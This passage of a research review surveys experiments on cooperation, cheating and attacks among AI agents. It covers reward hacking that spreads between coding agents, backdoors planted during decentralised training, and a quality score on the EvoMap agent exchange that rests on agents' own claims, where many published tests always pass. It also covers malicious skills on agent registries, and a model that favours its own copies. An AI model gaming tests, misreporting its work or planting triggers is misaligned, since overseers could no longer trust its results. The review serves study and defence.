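Tewolde and colleagues reject relying on prosocial aims because whoever runs an open network cannot choose the aims of strangers' agents. Selection can also work against such aims, as it did against GPT-4o when there was no rule. Huang and colleagues concede that a single selfish agent can make cooperation collapse, and suggest that agents check one another's code or instructions for prosocial aims.

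The two sets of results are compatible, because in *CoopEval* a contract could refer to every action that affected payoffs. Rules can largely sustain cooperation when an operator can observe such actions, but they are less effective when it cannot. Improving the verifier makes rules more effective whatever the agents' aims. Giving agents prosocial aims can also help, and is more practical for an operator that trains or instructs all of them itself.

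### Cooperation for gain or out of regard for others

A model's score does not reveal why it cooperated. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, propose four ways to find out:

- Change whether cooperation can bring a later benefit, for instance by making actions public, but describe the other agent in the same way. If behaviour changes, the model was cooperating at least partly for gain.
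- Let the model give up something that the other agent would like but could not use to repay it, such as a more pleasant task. Doing so in a single encounter suggests regard for the other agent.
- Describe the other agent in two ways that imply the same future benefit. If behaviour changes, regard for the other agent probably plays a part.
- Describe it in two ways that imply different future benefits. If behaviour does *not* change, cooperation for gain is less likely.

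In a simulated economy where models earn credits to pay for their own upkeep, GPT Sol 5.6 and GLM 5.3 were more generous when their actions were public. This suggests that they cooperated partly for gain. Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to nearly every other agent, and publicity made little difference. Sharing can therefore have different causes in different models. Perrault and Wilder stress that the framing of a task can greatly change these patterns.

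*CoopEval* comes closest to the first method because it added rules that made cooperation pay and kept everything else the same. The large rise in scores suggests that models cooperated for gain, which is also the reason they most often gave. But the researchers had told them to pursue their own points, so the scores show how well models follow that instruction, not what goals they would pursue without it. Stated reasons can also mislead. Perrault and Wilder found that GPT Sol 5.6 sometimes changed its behaviour in ways that its reasoning summaries barely mentioned.

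Why agents cooperate matters to an operator because it affects when they will stop. Agents that cooperate for gain should stop once they find a fake that the verifier accepts. Agents that cooperate out of regard for others may continue, but they may also protect an agent that cheats, especially if it is a copy of themselves. When Perrault and Wilder told Claude Fable 5.1 that they would judge it by its average result over many simulations, it began to give more weight to credits for its own copies than to credits for other agents. In a network where one owner runs many copies of the same model, that preference would favour the owner's copies over all other agents.

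## Experiments on corrupted training and the spread of cheating

In the last section's games, agents could affect only one another's points. When an agent shares a solved task or a piece of code, others can also learn from it, and they may learn more than the solution. Researchers have studied the effects of corrupting some of these shared examples, both when models train on one another's answers and when already trained models read one another's code.

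### How models train on one another's answers

In decentralised reinforcement learning, each participant scores its own answers and those it receives from others, then trains its own model on them, as in the Gensyn experiment described earlier. Many systems use a method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares all the answers to the same question. Each answer gets an *advantage*:

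(its reward − the group's average reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

Suppose a question has 12 answers, and each earns a reward of 1 if its final result is correct and 0 if not. If six are correct, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so correct answers have an advantage of 1 and wrong ones −1. GRPO applies an answer's advantage to every word in it. If a correct answer contains an irrelevant sentence, training makes that sentence more likely along with the reasoning around it.

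Harmless habits spread this way too. Amico and colleagues at first gave their eight models an extra reward for formatting answers correctly, but dropped it because the right format spread through the group almost immediately. Liu, Ram and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models*, compared three ways for different kinds of models to share experience. In the cases they tested, sharing only successes worked best overall. Such a rule filters out wrong answers but not correct answers that contain something harmful.

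### Correct answers with harmful additions

Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, tested answers of this kind. Four models with 1.5 billion parameters each trained together for 100 rounds on mathematics or coding problems. One of the four participants was malicious, so it supplied 25% of the answers. Its answers earned full marks but contained one of four additions. The researchers also tried two defences, a probability check and a judge:

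| Addition | Effect on honest models without a defence | Probability check | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase | Almost all answers included it after 40 rounds | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| An outside code library | Over 50% of answers included it | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| A false equation (2 and 2 make 5) | About 90% success | Failed | Failed until about round 50, after which the models unlearned it |
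| Needless length | Answers more than doubled in length | Failed | Failed |

For the probability check, each participant runs incoming answers through its own copy of the model and rejects any answer containing a word outside the model's 50 most likely words at that point. This takes little computing power but works only if everyone has the same model. The check missed the false equation because "5" was already a fairly likely continuation of "2 + 2 =" under the model.

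The judge is a separate model with 14 billion parameters that reads each answer and cancels the reward if it finds anything malicious. It works for participants with different models, but it rejected about a quarter of the good solutions the researchers gave it. When they asked for a verdict without reasoning, it accepted 95% of good solutions but missed 86% of answers with the irrelevant phrase, compared with 4% when it reasoned first. A larger judge, with 32 billion parameters, missed 37% of them even with reasoning. Neither defence can easily tell a padded answer from a legitimately long one, and Blagoev and colleagues suggest a length limit for each kind of task.

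An attack's success also depends on how participants divide the work. If they all answer the same questions, honest answers compete with malicious ones in every group, and the phrase attack failed when the malicious share was very low. If each participant answers different questions, a malicious participant supplies every answer in its groups, and reducing the malicious share hardly weakened the false-equation attack. An operator can therefore gain some protection by sending each question to several participants, although the participants then cover fewer questions between them.

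Participants also have little reason to screen the answers they receive. Blagoev and colleagues tried letting the models in training judge incoming answers themselves, and this worked poorly. They note that a model maximises its reward by accepting every answer, because the malicious ones are correct and raise its score. The reward does not reflect the harm, so someone who cares about more than the reward has to do the screening.

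These results may overstate how well the defences work, because none of the attackers tried to get around them. An attacker might, for example, include text that misleads the judge.

### A hidden behaviour that survived safety training

Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, studied participants that train a single model together, each holding a different part. The researchers split a 1-billion-parameter model into four parts and trained it on conversations about finance. The one malicious participant held a middle part and could see only the numbers that passed between the parts, not the training text or the model's answers.

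Even so, it planted a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a secret word. With that word in the prompt, the finished model answered 94% of unsafe requests, compared with about 20% after training without an attack. The attack hardly changed the model's performance on the finance task, so an operator who measured only that would not have noticed it. After further safety training, the backdoor still worked for about 60% of unsafe requests.

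The study covers one small model and tests no other defence. It does expose a gap in robust averaging. A median or trimmed mean needs several versions of the same update to compare, and here only one participant trained each part. Fines would not have helped either, because an operator must detect an attack before fining anyone for it.

### Tests that no honest program could pass

Cheating can also spread without an attacker. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments, whose design and analysis were fixed beforehand. *Reward hacking* is earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it took part in.

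Each agent received a programming problem and a set of visible tests. One test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing special code for particular test inputs. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the faulty test, or stop and report the fault. A cheating agent typically made its program return the wrong answer for that test's input.

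In the team experiments, agents could also open a record of the programs their teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labelled each program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, compared with 33% in the first round of teamwork, when the record was still empty. The rise came from an extra sentence in the team instructions, not from teamwork itself. The sentence explained that programs that pass the visible tests are accepted. When Vaid gave it to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, and when team members did not get it, only 4 of 68 did.

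In later rounds, 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Seeing one example was usually enough to lead an agent to cheat. In a separate experiment, the share of GPT-5.6 Luna agents that cheated rose from 44% when the record contained no cheat to 96% when it contained one accepted cheat. With GPT-4.1, the same change raised the share from 9% to 86%. GPT-5.6 Terra copied less, and its share went up from 17% to 58%.

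### Permission or method

Agents that see another agent's cheat accepted may infer that cheating is allowed, and they also see how to do it. To separate these effects, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. When the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 96% of agents copied it. When the record had one more line showing that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the author, 68% still copied it.

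In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The next agents saw the cheats in the record, nearly all labelled as rejected, and 34% of these agents cheated. The effect of seeing a cheat is uncertain, because the rate among agents that had seen none ranged from 6% to 44%, depending on whether they had read the sentence about acceptance.

Other results suggest that permission matters. Agents often mentioned in their written reasoning that the cheat had been accepted. Vaid also trained a detector to find signs of permission in the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-8B. Its scale runs from 0, for an agent working alone, to 1, for an agent told that it may cheat. Agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49, and those that saw the same cheat without a label scored 0.35. The margins of error overlap, so this difference is weak support.

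But the example itself also matters. In 48 of 84 cases, agents copied cheats that other agents had written; they copied the experimenter's cheats in only 11 of 84. Adding a note that the test was faulty reduced copying from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1, though only from 95% to 81% for GPT-5.6 Luna. An operator that finds a flaw in its verifier may therefore reduce copying somewhat by announcing the flaw, even before fixing it.

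### Neighbours and warnings

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest programs of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest work. When the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

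Across the networks, 44% of agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Copying may not explain all of this difference. If one problem tempted many agents to cheat, those agents would also tend to have cheating neighbours, even if none had copied another. Seeing honest teammates fail can also lead agents to cheat. In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none of those with an empty record.

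When the planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test and the rule, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%. In smaller teams without labels, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning reduced this to 12 of 80, and two warnings to 2 of 80.

After a warning, agents were much more likely to copy a cheat that the record had already accepted (82%) than an unlabelled one (20%). Vaid therefore recommends accepting a program only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure that warnings reach the team before then. The honest agents in these networks warned the others because the experiment required it. If posting a warning reduced their own payoff, agents might leave it to others, as agents did with punishment in the simulated market described earlier.

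### Models that copy and models that refuse

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. With an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

A different experiment ranked other models from the same companies almost the opposite way. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, first trained two smaller open models with a grader that programs could trick, until the models cheated regularly. The researchers then gave programs by these models to 14 other models as examples, before asking them to solve different problems. One of the cheating models usually added a file that changed how test results were reported. The other usually ended the test run early with a signal of success. These are the shares of programs that cheated after seven of the models had seen ten examples:

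| Model | After the altered-report examples | After the early-exit examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Hu and colleagues suggest that models copied the altered-report cheat more often because its file looks like ordinary testing code. They add that a model that rarely copies a cheat may be unable to make it work rather than unwilling to use it. Vaid thinks inability is an unlikely explanation for Claude Opus 5.5, which identified the faulty test every time.

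A model that rarely cheats in one setting may cheat more in another. Hu and colleagues also let models revise programs that had failed, using the grader's error messages. After ten examples of the altered-report cheat, GPT-5.5 then cheated in 25% of the cases where its first attempt had failed. An operator that admits only models that do well on one such test could therefore still admit a model that cheats in other settings.

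### When copied cheats multiply

Cheats may die out if honest agents produce enough good work for others to copy instead. Hu and colleagues describe this with a formula. Suppose each agent sees *k* programs that have passed the grader, and a small share *x* of these are cheats. The chance that an agent sees one cheat is then about *kx*. Let θ be the probability that it cheats successfully after seeing one, and *u* the probability that its program passes when it has seen none. Among the programs that pass in the next round, the share of cheats is about *Rx*, where

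*R* = *k*θ/*u*

Cheating spreads if *R* is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose *k* is 5 and θ is 0.1. If 80% of honest attempts pass, *R* is about 0.6, so cheats become rarer each round. If the problems are harder and only 30% pass, *R* is about 1.7, so cheats become more common. Cheating therefore spreads most easily on hard problems, where agents may most need one another's help.

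The experiments fit this pattern. Hu and colleagues passed programs along chains of agents, each of which learned from the one before. Over the full set of problems, cheating made up a smaller share of the programs as agents added honest solutions. But on hard problems, several models kept cheating long after the original cheating model had left the chain. In chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, the early-exit cheat became more common, and the agents justified it more often and more persuasively in code comments.

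A verifier can reduce *R* without fines. If it catches a share *p* of cheats and wrongly rejects a share *q* of honest programs, then by the same reasoning it multiplies *R* by (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*). With *p* at 50% and *q* at 5%, an *R* of 1.7 falls to about 0.9. This assumes that agents never see the rejected programs, but Vaid's agents could see them, and many copied them.

In Hu and colleagues' tests, AI verifiers blocked most cheats, but most verifiers let more through when told that a program had passed the grader. The verifiers that blocked nearly all cheats also rejected some honest work.

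Cheating can benefit a model even if no other agent copies it. An agent that assigned tasks based on past results often gave more of them to the cheating model than to an honest version of the same model. In a network that pays for completed tasks, the cheating model would then earn more, and other agents would encounter more of its code.

### Imitation and best responses

In Vaid's experiments, cheating rose from a few per cent of agents to nearly all of them when the examples and labels changed, even though the rule against cheating and the faulty test stayed the same. These results do not fit neatly with game theory, in which other agents' actions matter to a rational agent because they affect the payoffs from its own choices.

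Calculation can explain part of this, since an agent that wants its program accepted learns from an accepted cheat that the trick works. But such an agent should be much less willing to copy a cheat after reading that the cheat's author has been penalised, and 68% of agents still copied it. This suggests that many agents took the record as a guide to normal behaviour, or reused the nearest working example.

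Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, found that fines can also change what agents consider acceptable. They had 12 models choose a supplier for a company. A new regulation required a certified supplier, but the cheapest certified supplier cost $5,200 and an uncertified one cost $2,800. When the prompt stated the requirement without mentioning a fine, Gemini 3 Flash always obeyed it. When the prompt added that the fine was $2,400 and an audit was unlikely, it obeyed only 34% of the time. When the fine was $7,200 and an audit was likely, it always obeyed.

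Okamoto and colleagues explain this by saying that a small fine turns a prohibition into a price. A calculating agent might also have assumed that an unstated penalty was larger than $2,400. Either way, a fine too small to make faking unprofitable could be worse than no fine. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash, however, obeyed the requirement every time, with or without the small fine.

News about other companies also had large effects. When only the small fine applied and the prompt described the regulation without saying that it was mandatory, Grok 4.1 Fast obeyed 8% of the time. When told that another company had been fined, it obeyed 92% of the time. News that another company had escaped an audit clearly reduced obedience in only two of the 12 models. An operator may therefore gain more from publicising the penalties it imposes than it loses when a cheat goes unpunished.

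If agents imitate one another, honesty can collapse even when it is an equilibrium. As a hypothetical example not taken from these papers, suppose ten agents see all of one another's labelled work and respond at the rates Vaid measured. Each has a 4% chance of cheating after a round of honest work and a 94% chance after seeing an accepted cheat. The chance that nobody cheats in the first five rounds is 0.96^50, or 13%. After the first accepted cheat, about nine of the ten agents will cheat in the next round, and a return to honesty is very unlikely.

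This calculation does not include payoffs, so rewards and fines would prevent the collapse only if they changed those two percentages. An operator could also change them by hiding cheats, withholding the "accepted" label until it has checked the work properly, or choosing models that do not copy. The percentages come from one model on problems it could pass only by cheating, so they are probably too pessimistic for ordinary work.

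### Avoiding malicious partners

Agents can also protect themselves by choosing whom they learn from. Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *AEP*, describe a protocol that lets agents find partners and exchange notes and skills. Agents keep signed records of their dealings and use them to give one another trust scores. An agent contacts only partners whose score is high enough, and checks what they send before storing it. A partner that sends harmful material loses trust.

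The experiment tested the protocol on coding tasks in a medium-sized simulated network. Malicious agents behaved normally until contacted, then sent corrupted material that looked harmless. In the comparison methods, agents sent requests either directly to partners they knew or to every partner they could reach, with or without a model that filtered messages. The table shows how much of the task score was lost with each method, and its last column shows how often agents contacted malicious partners early and late in the run.

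| Method | Loss with 10% malicious | Loss with 40% malicious | Malicious contacts with 40% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 2% | 100% | 33%, then 33% |
| Direct requests with filter | 36% | 50% | 33%, then 33% |
| Broadcast | 0% | 35% | 40%, then 40% |
| Broadcast with filter | 0% | 30% | 40%, then 40% |
| AEP | 0% | 3.5% | 50%, then 0% |

With 10% malicious agents, AEP also reduced malicious contacts from 17% to zero, which fits the earlier results on cutting ties with cheats. Checking incoming material was just as important. When Wang and colleagues removed the safety checks in a separate test, every attempt to inject false knowledge succeeded.

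The numbers are rough because each run had only a few tasks. This may be why, with 10% malicious agents, adding a filter to direct requests appeared to increase the loss from 2% to 36%. The attackers were also fairly easy to identify, since they sent corrupted material whenever contacted. An attacker that helped for a long time before doing harm, or one that planted a backdoor, would be harder to avoid.

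Trust scores also depend on somebody recognising bad work. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the agents that assigned tasks relied on past results too, and favoured the cheating model because its programs had passed.

### One main model, short runs and little lasting change

About 80% of Vaid's agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and models differ enough that another one could have given much lower rates. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments. The first rounds of the team experiment show that cheats can appear without being planted, but not how often they would in a real network.

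Every problem had a test that no honest program could pass, and Hu and colleagues' results suggest that this matters a great deal. In one of their experiments, an agent combined programs from a cheating model and three honest ones into a final submission, which almost never contained a cheat when at least one honest program had passed the grader.

The effects also faded quickly outside the original setting. Vaid's networks ran for only five rounds on the first problem, and when they moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a different experiment, among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only written notes from the first agent, the figures were 39% and 32%.

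Stored notes can have longer-lasting effects in other settings. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents save lessons from harmless tasks and consult them later, without changing the models' parameters. All seven models tested then carried out more harmful requests. On one set of web tasks, the share GPT-4o carried out rose from 37% to 50%. The agents did not recover as they gathered more experience. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the agents learned from the lessons how to finish tasks but not when to refuse. Honest contributions could therefore make an agent less safe, although these agents learned only from their own experience.

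The copying experiments did not change the agents' parameters. Shared training did change the parameters of honest models, but the models were very small and the corruption came from deliberate attackers. None of these studies tested whether a cheat that agents copy from one another becomes permanent when they later train on the results.

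## An open exchange of agent instructions, measured

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the agents, the tasks and the rewards. On EvoMap, the exchange that pays agents in credits for publishing instructions, owners bring their own agents and nobody selects them. Ye and colleagues collected its public records from 11 February to 30 March 2026. The records cover 128,054 agents, more than 1.5 million shared items, which EvoMap calls *assets*, and 92,414 *bounties*, which are tasks that users post for agents to solve. About half of the bounties offer a reward.

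### From a fix to a payment

Each agent runs a program called Evolver on its owner's machine and exchanges assets through a central server, the Hub. An agent that meets a problem, such as a request that keeps timing out, goes through these steps:

1. It looks for a matching asset in its own store, and then on the Hub.
2. If it finds none, it writes its own in two parts, each of which counts as an asset. A *Gene* is a template for a type of problem. It states when to use the template, what the agent must leave alone and which test commands have to pass. A *Capsule* is a specific fix, such as the code that stops the timeouts.
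3. It applies the fix and runs the Gene's test commands. If any of them fails, it reverses the change.
4. If its owner has turned sharing on, it sends both parts to the Hub, with its own account of how well the fix works and how much code it changed.
5. The Hub rejects near-copies and scores everything else. It can *promote* assets that score at least 25 out of 100, which lets other agents find them.

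The same agent therefore writes the fix, writes the test and reports the result. EvoMap's *Evolution Mechanism* lists further conditions for promotion, including a confidence of at least 0.5 and at least one success, but the agent itself reports both.

| Action | Credits earned |
|---|---|
| Registering a new agent | 200 |
| Getting an asset promoted | 20 |
| Another agent fetches the asset | 0 to 12 each time, depending on its score |
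| Reporting on a test of another agent's asset | 10 to 30 |
| Winning a bounty | Set by whoever posted it |

Agents spend credits to publish and to fetch. In an example from EvoMap's *Reputation System*, an average agent spends 2 credits to publish, and an agent with a poor record spends up to 6. Verified creators can withdraw the credits they earn from marketplace sales and bounties as money, according to EvoMap's *Credits & Billing Explained*.

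### A quality score built on claims

The official formula for the score, with each part measured from 0 to 100, is

score = 0.35 × intrinsic + 0.30 × usage + 0.20 × social + 0.15 × freshness

- *Intrinsic* averages six measures: the agent's confidence in the fix, its number of successes in a row, the size of the change (smaller is better), the number of conditions that trigger the asset, the length of the summary and the publisher's reputation.
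- *Usage* measures how often other agents fetch and apply the asset.
- *Social* reflects other agents' votes and reviews.
- *Freshness* falls if nobody uses the asset.

There was hardly any usage or voting to provide evidence from other agents. About 99% of assets had no votes, and 99% had a usage value below 10, which adds less than 3 points to the score. Freshness varied little because 73% of assets were less than 30 days old. Differences in score therefore came mostly from the intrinsic part, where the publishing agent supplies five of the six measures.

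Ye and colleagues also estimated the weights from the scores the Hub had assigned, and got 0.35, 0.29, 0.17 and 0.10. The last two estimates are too uncertain to support the paper's conclusion that the Hub departs from its official formula, because there were so few votes and so little variation in age.

Reputation, the sixth measure, is supposed to reflect an agent's record, but an agent can build it without anyone using its work. Every agent starts at 50 out of 100. Suppose the Hub promotes all of an agent's first 30 assets, with an average score of 40, and nobody fetches any of them. EvoMap's formula then gives the agent a reputation of 50 + 25 + 5.2, or about 80. At a reputation of 70 or more, an agent's claims about its assets count in full, while a new agent's count for 65%.

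### What agents published

The Hub promoted 75% of assets, but other agents never fetched 98% of them. *Homepage Data Explained*, published by the Hub's operator, EvoMap, gives a promotion rate of 81.2% for Capsules and calls 70% to 90% the healthy range.

Agents use the exchange, but only a tiny part of what it holds. EvoMap reports a total of 15.7 million fetches. In the study's data, among assets fetched at least once, those that resembled a group of other assets averaged 648 fetches, and the rest averaged 247. According to the Hub's records, agents successfully applied 97% of the Capsules they fetched. Many of the unused assets had been available for only a few weeks.

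Within groups of similar assets, 92.8% of the assets that agents fetched were older than 90% of the others in their group. Older assets have had more time to collect fetches, so this figure may exaggerate the advantage of being early.

Publication was concentrated as well. The top 10% of agents held 82.1% of promoted assets, and only 19% of agents had an asset that anyone fetched. A few hard-working agents could produce the same pattern honestly, so the tests are more revealing:

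| Test commands in the Gene | Share of Genes |
|---|---|
| None | 66.0% |
| Commands that always pass | 18.2% |
| Apparently real tests | 15.8% |

A typical command that always passes prints "ok" or checks that true is true. Ye and colleagues recognised most of these by their wording. They ran the doubtful ones in an isolated environment without the Capsule, where a real test should fail because it has nothing to test. Some tests may have failed there for other reasons, so 15.8% is an upper limit.

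The Hub was also supposed to keep a history of how agents arrived at each fix. The snapshot contained 95 such records for almost 800,000 Capsules.

Agents solved only 18% of bounties, and the top 10% of agents took 74% of the credits. Winning assets had a median score of 38.7, against 35.5 for the others. Ye and colleagues suggest the score may therefore partly reflect problem-solving ability. But the Hub uses the score to help choose the winners, so the gap could appear even if the score were unrelated to that ability.

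### How much false claims can achieve

To test the score directly, Ye and colleagues published assets with invented claims. As content, they used paraphrased abstracts of academic papers, which do not fix anything. They tried each set of claims 30 times, always from newly registered agents:

| Claims | Average score | Percentile among promoted Capsules |
|---|---|---|
| Worst values | 23.9 | 2nd |
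| "Median" values | 38.6 | 65th |
| Best values | 40.2 | 75th |
| Best values, except for a very large change | 36.0 | 52nd |

Moving from the median claims to the best ones raised the score by only 1.6 points, so an agent whose claims are already typical gains little. This small increase moved the assets up ten percentiles because scores lie close together.

However, the comparison probably understates what lying can achieve. The "median" profile has 323 claimed successes in a row, but the median in the study's own breakdown is 4. The formula gives full marks for ten, so the baseline already had the maximum on that measure. With 4 claimed successes and the rest of the profile unchanged, the score was 35.4, at the 47th percentile. An agent starting there would gain almost 5 points and 28 percentiles by making the best claims.

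An established agent with a high reputation could also have gained more than the experiment shows, if the Hub was already discounting newcomers' claims at the time. Without a discount, moving from the "median" profile to the best one would add 4.8 points under the published formula, instead of 1.6. Agents with poor work have the most to gain, because going from the worst claims to the best adds 16 points and takes an asset past the promotion threshold of 25.

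The content of these assets is more troubling than the 1.6 points. Paper abstracts with ordinary claims attached outscored 65% of the Capsules the Hub had promoted, so the score did not measure whether a fix worked.

The experiment shows that agents could tune their claims this way, but there is little sign that many had. Only six promoted Capsules in the records fully matched the best profile, and only 1.4% had a claimed change as small as the one in that profile.

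### What the rules reward

Ye and colleagues conclude that agents earn most of their credits by publishing, because a promoted asset earns credits whether or not anyone uses it. They do not report total credits by source, and their other figures leave the conclusion uncertain. At a promotion rate of 75%, an asset earns an average of 15 credits from promotion. If 2% of assets attract between 247 and 648 fetches each, and each fetch earns 2 to 5 credits, the average asset earns another 10 to 65 credits from use. Use may therefore earn agents as many credits as promotion overall, but nearly all the credits from use go to that 2% of assets.

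An agent that spends its computing power on publishing therefore usually earns more credits than it pays in fees. The following calculation uses the low end of that range and does not come from the study. Each asset brings in 15 credits from promotion and 10 from use, and costs 2 to publish, which leaves 23. Suppose writing and running a proper test doubles the computing power needed per asset. With the same computing power, the agent can publish 20 untested assets and net 460 credits, or publish ten tested ones and net 230.

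Testing would be worthwhile for an agent only if it raised the chance that other agents fetch its asset from 2% to nearly 7%. The study provides no evidence that it does, and careful testing takes time when early assets attract the most use. An agent that tests thoroughly while the others do not would therefore earn less, even though everyone searching the exchange would benefit if all agents tested.

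Other rules push in the same direction:

- Registering brings in 200 credits, enough for 100 publications at the average price. An agent with a bad record can also return under a new name with a reputation of 50, so the exchange pays for the new identities that make penalties ineffective.
- The Hub withholds the 20 credits if an asset closely resembles an existing one. This discourages exact repetition but rewards variety rather than usefulness, and a language model can easily paraphrase.
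- By August 2026, every agent connected to the Hub also acted as a validator by default, according to EvoMap's *Evolver* (2026). Validators run the publisher's own test commands and report whether they pass.

A command that prints "ok" passes on every validator's machine, while a real test may fail on a machine that lacks some component. Promotion requires that a majority of validators do not report failure, so an empty test is the safer choice. EvoMap also penalises validators that disagree with the consensus, which gives them a reason to report what they expect the others to report. Under the audit condition derived earlier, raising the reward would only make empty work more attractive, because this verification process rejects honest work more often than empty work.

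### What the records do not show about intent

The records show what agents published, but not why. Ye and colleagues write that agents "learn to bypass" the test requirement, but a count of tests in a single snapshot cannot show learning. They would have to follow individual agents over time and find that those agents stopped writing real tests after empty ones had passed.

A missing test is not always cheating either. Evolver accepts only commands that start with the name of one of three JavaScript tools. Many of the assets that nobody fetched were for generating content, and these tools offer no obvious way to test whether, for example, a product description is well written. Other Genes may have no test because the model that wrote them skipped writing one, or because the owner's software never prompted for one.

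It is also unclear how often owners were involved. According to EvoMap, agents running in continuous mode claim and complete bounties without human intervention. An owner who only switched an agent on may not know what it has published.

Some owners did set out to collect credits. In a user forum that Ye and colleagues searched, one person explained that "farming" credits takes two AIs, one to claim tasks and generate content and another to review and publish it. ClawHub hosts *EvoMap Bounty Hunter*, a user's instructions to agents for earning credits on EvoMap, including by submitting validation reports. Neither example shows how common the practice is. Other forum users complained that their agents used up credits and computing power and got little in return.

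The motive matters less to an operator than it might seem, because changing the payments could work in either case. If owners are farming credits, they should respond to the change directly. If a model or a default setting is responsible, the change would work only once somebody noticed the lost income and adjusted the software.

### Running the tests and checking the changes

Ye and colleagues recommend that EvoMap run the tests and use Git, a program that records changes to files, to check claims about the size of a change.

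To catch a command that always passes, the first remedy would require the Hub to run each test with and without the fix, and to accept the asset only if the test passed with the fix and failed without it. Checking only that the commands pass, as the validators do, would miss such a command. The Hub would also have to refuse assets that have no test.

If this procedure caught 90% of empty tests and wrongly rejected 10% of real ones, a promotion reward of 20 credits could favor real tests even without a fine. The audit condition implies that agents would do better to write a real test as long as it cost them at most 16 credits more than an empty one. At present, that limit is zero or less.

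Agents could adapt, though, for example by writing a test that only checks whether the Capsule's file exists, which would pass with the fix and fail without it. If tricks like this reduced the detection rate to 30%, a real test would be worth writing only if it cost at most 4 extra credits. The operator would then need tests written by someone other than the publisher, and would have to hide them until after submission. Writing them for hundreds of thousands of assets would take a lot of work, and most of those assets will never be used. Testing an asset only when another agent first requests it would avoid most of that work.

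The second remedy takes less work but achieves less. Evolver already uses Git to measure changes on the owner's machine, but an agent can send the Hub any number. Requiring the actual change history would make that harder. In the experiment, the claimed size of the change accounted for 4.2 of the 16.3 points between the worst and best profiles, so about three-quarters of the range would still depend on other claims. An agent could also fabricate a history with one tiny change. Even if an agent truthfully reported that a fix changed five lines, other agents would not know whether the fix works.

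### Malicious skills on other exchanges

A useless asset wastes other agents' time, but a harmful one can give its author control of the machine that runs it. Researchers have studied this risk mainly in registries of skills, which are instruction files that often come with programs attached. Those programs usually run with all the permissions of the agent's user.

Estimates of the danger differ widely because studies count different things. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected skills from two public marketplaces in December 2025, scanned 31,132 of them and found at least one vulnerability in 26.1%. Vulnerabilities here include deliberate theft, careless code and permissions broader than a skill needs. More serious patterns that strongly suggest malice, such as disguised code, appeared in 5.2% of skills, but the scan could not confirm malice.

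A month later, a team with several of the same members looked for proof (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Do Not Mention This to the User*). They scanned 98,380 skills from the same two marketplaces and flagged 4,287 as suspicious. They ran these in isolated environments stocked with fake passwords and keys, and watched for theft. After reviewing the 762 that did something suspicious, they confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of those scanned. The true number is probably higher, because they did not run skills that passed the first scan and stopped each run after 60 seconds.

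A single actor produced 54.1% of the 157 confirmed cases, using a template that imitated well-known brands. The marketplaces removed all of the cases once they learned of them.

The figure is much higher on ClawHub, another large registry, going by the platform's own labels. Hu, Shang and Zhang (2026), in *Red Skills or Blue Skills?*, collected 26,502 skills up to 18 March 2026 and found that more than 30% were labelled suspicious or malicious. Many of the publishers with the most flagged skills were companies that showed no sign of bad intent. Their skills ran code or controlled other software, which is risky even when that is what the skill is for. The labels also conflict, since an AI reviewer rated as harmless about 20% of the skills that a virus scanner flagged.

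*SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a March 2026 Cisco report that one campaign had planted over 800 malicious skills on ClawHub, about 20% of the registry. That share implies a registry of about 4,000 skills, but Hu, Shang and Zhang counted 26,502 in the same month, of which 800 would be 3%. Cisco may have used an earlier count, since the registry was growing fast.

*MalSkillBench* (2026) finds that 86.3% of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub repositories told the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. It attributes this repetition to the sample coming from a few large campaigns. A scanner that recognised only this trick would look very effective on past attacks but might miss the next campaign. In another set of confirmed cases, *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) identifies 82 skills that hid an attack behind a harmless description, mostly to steal passwords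 and keys or to install malware.

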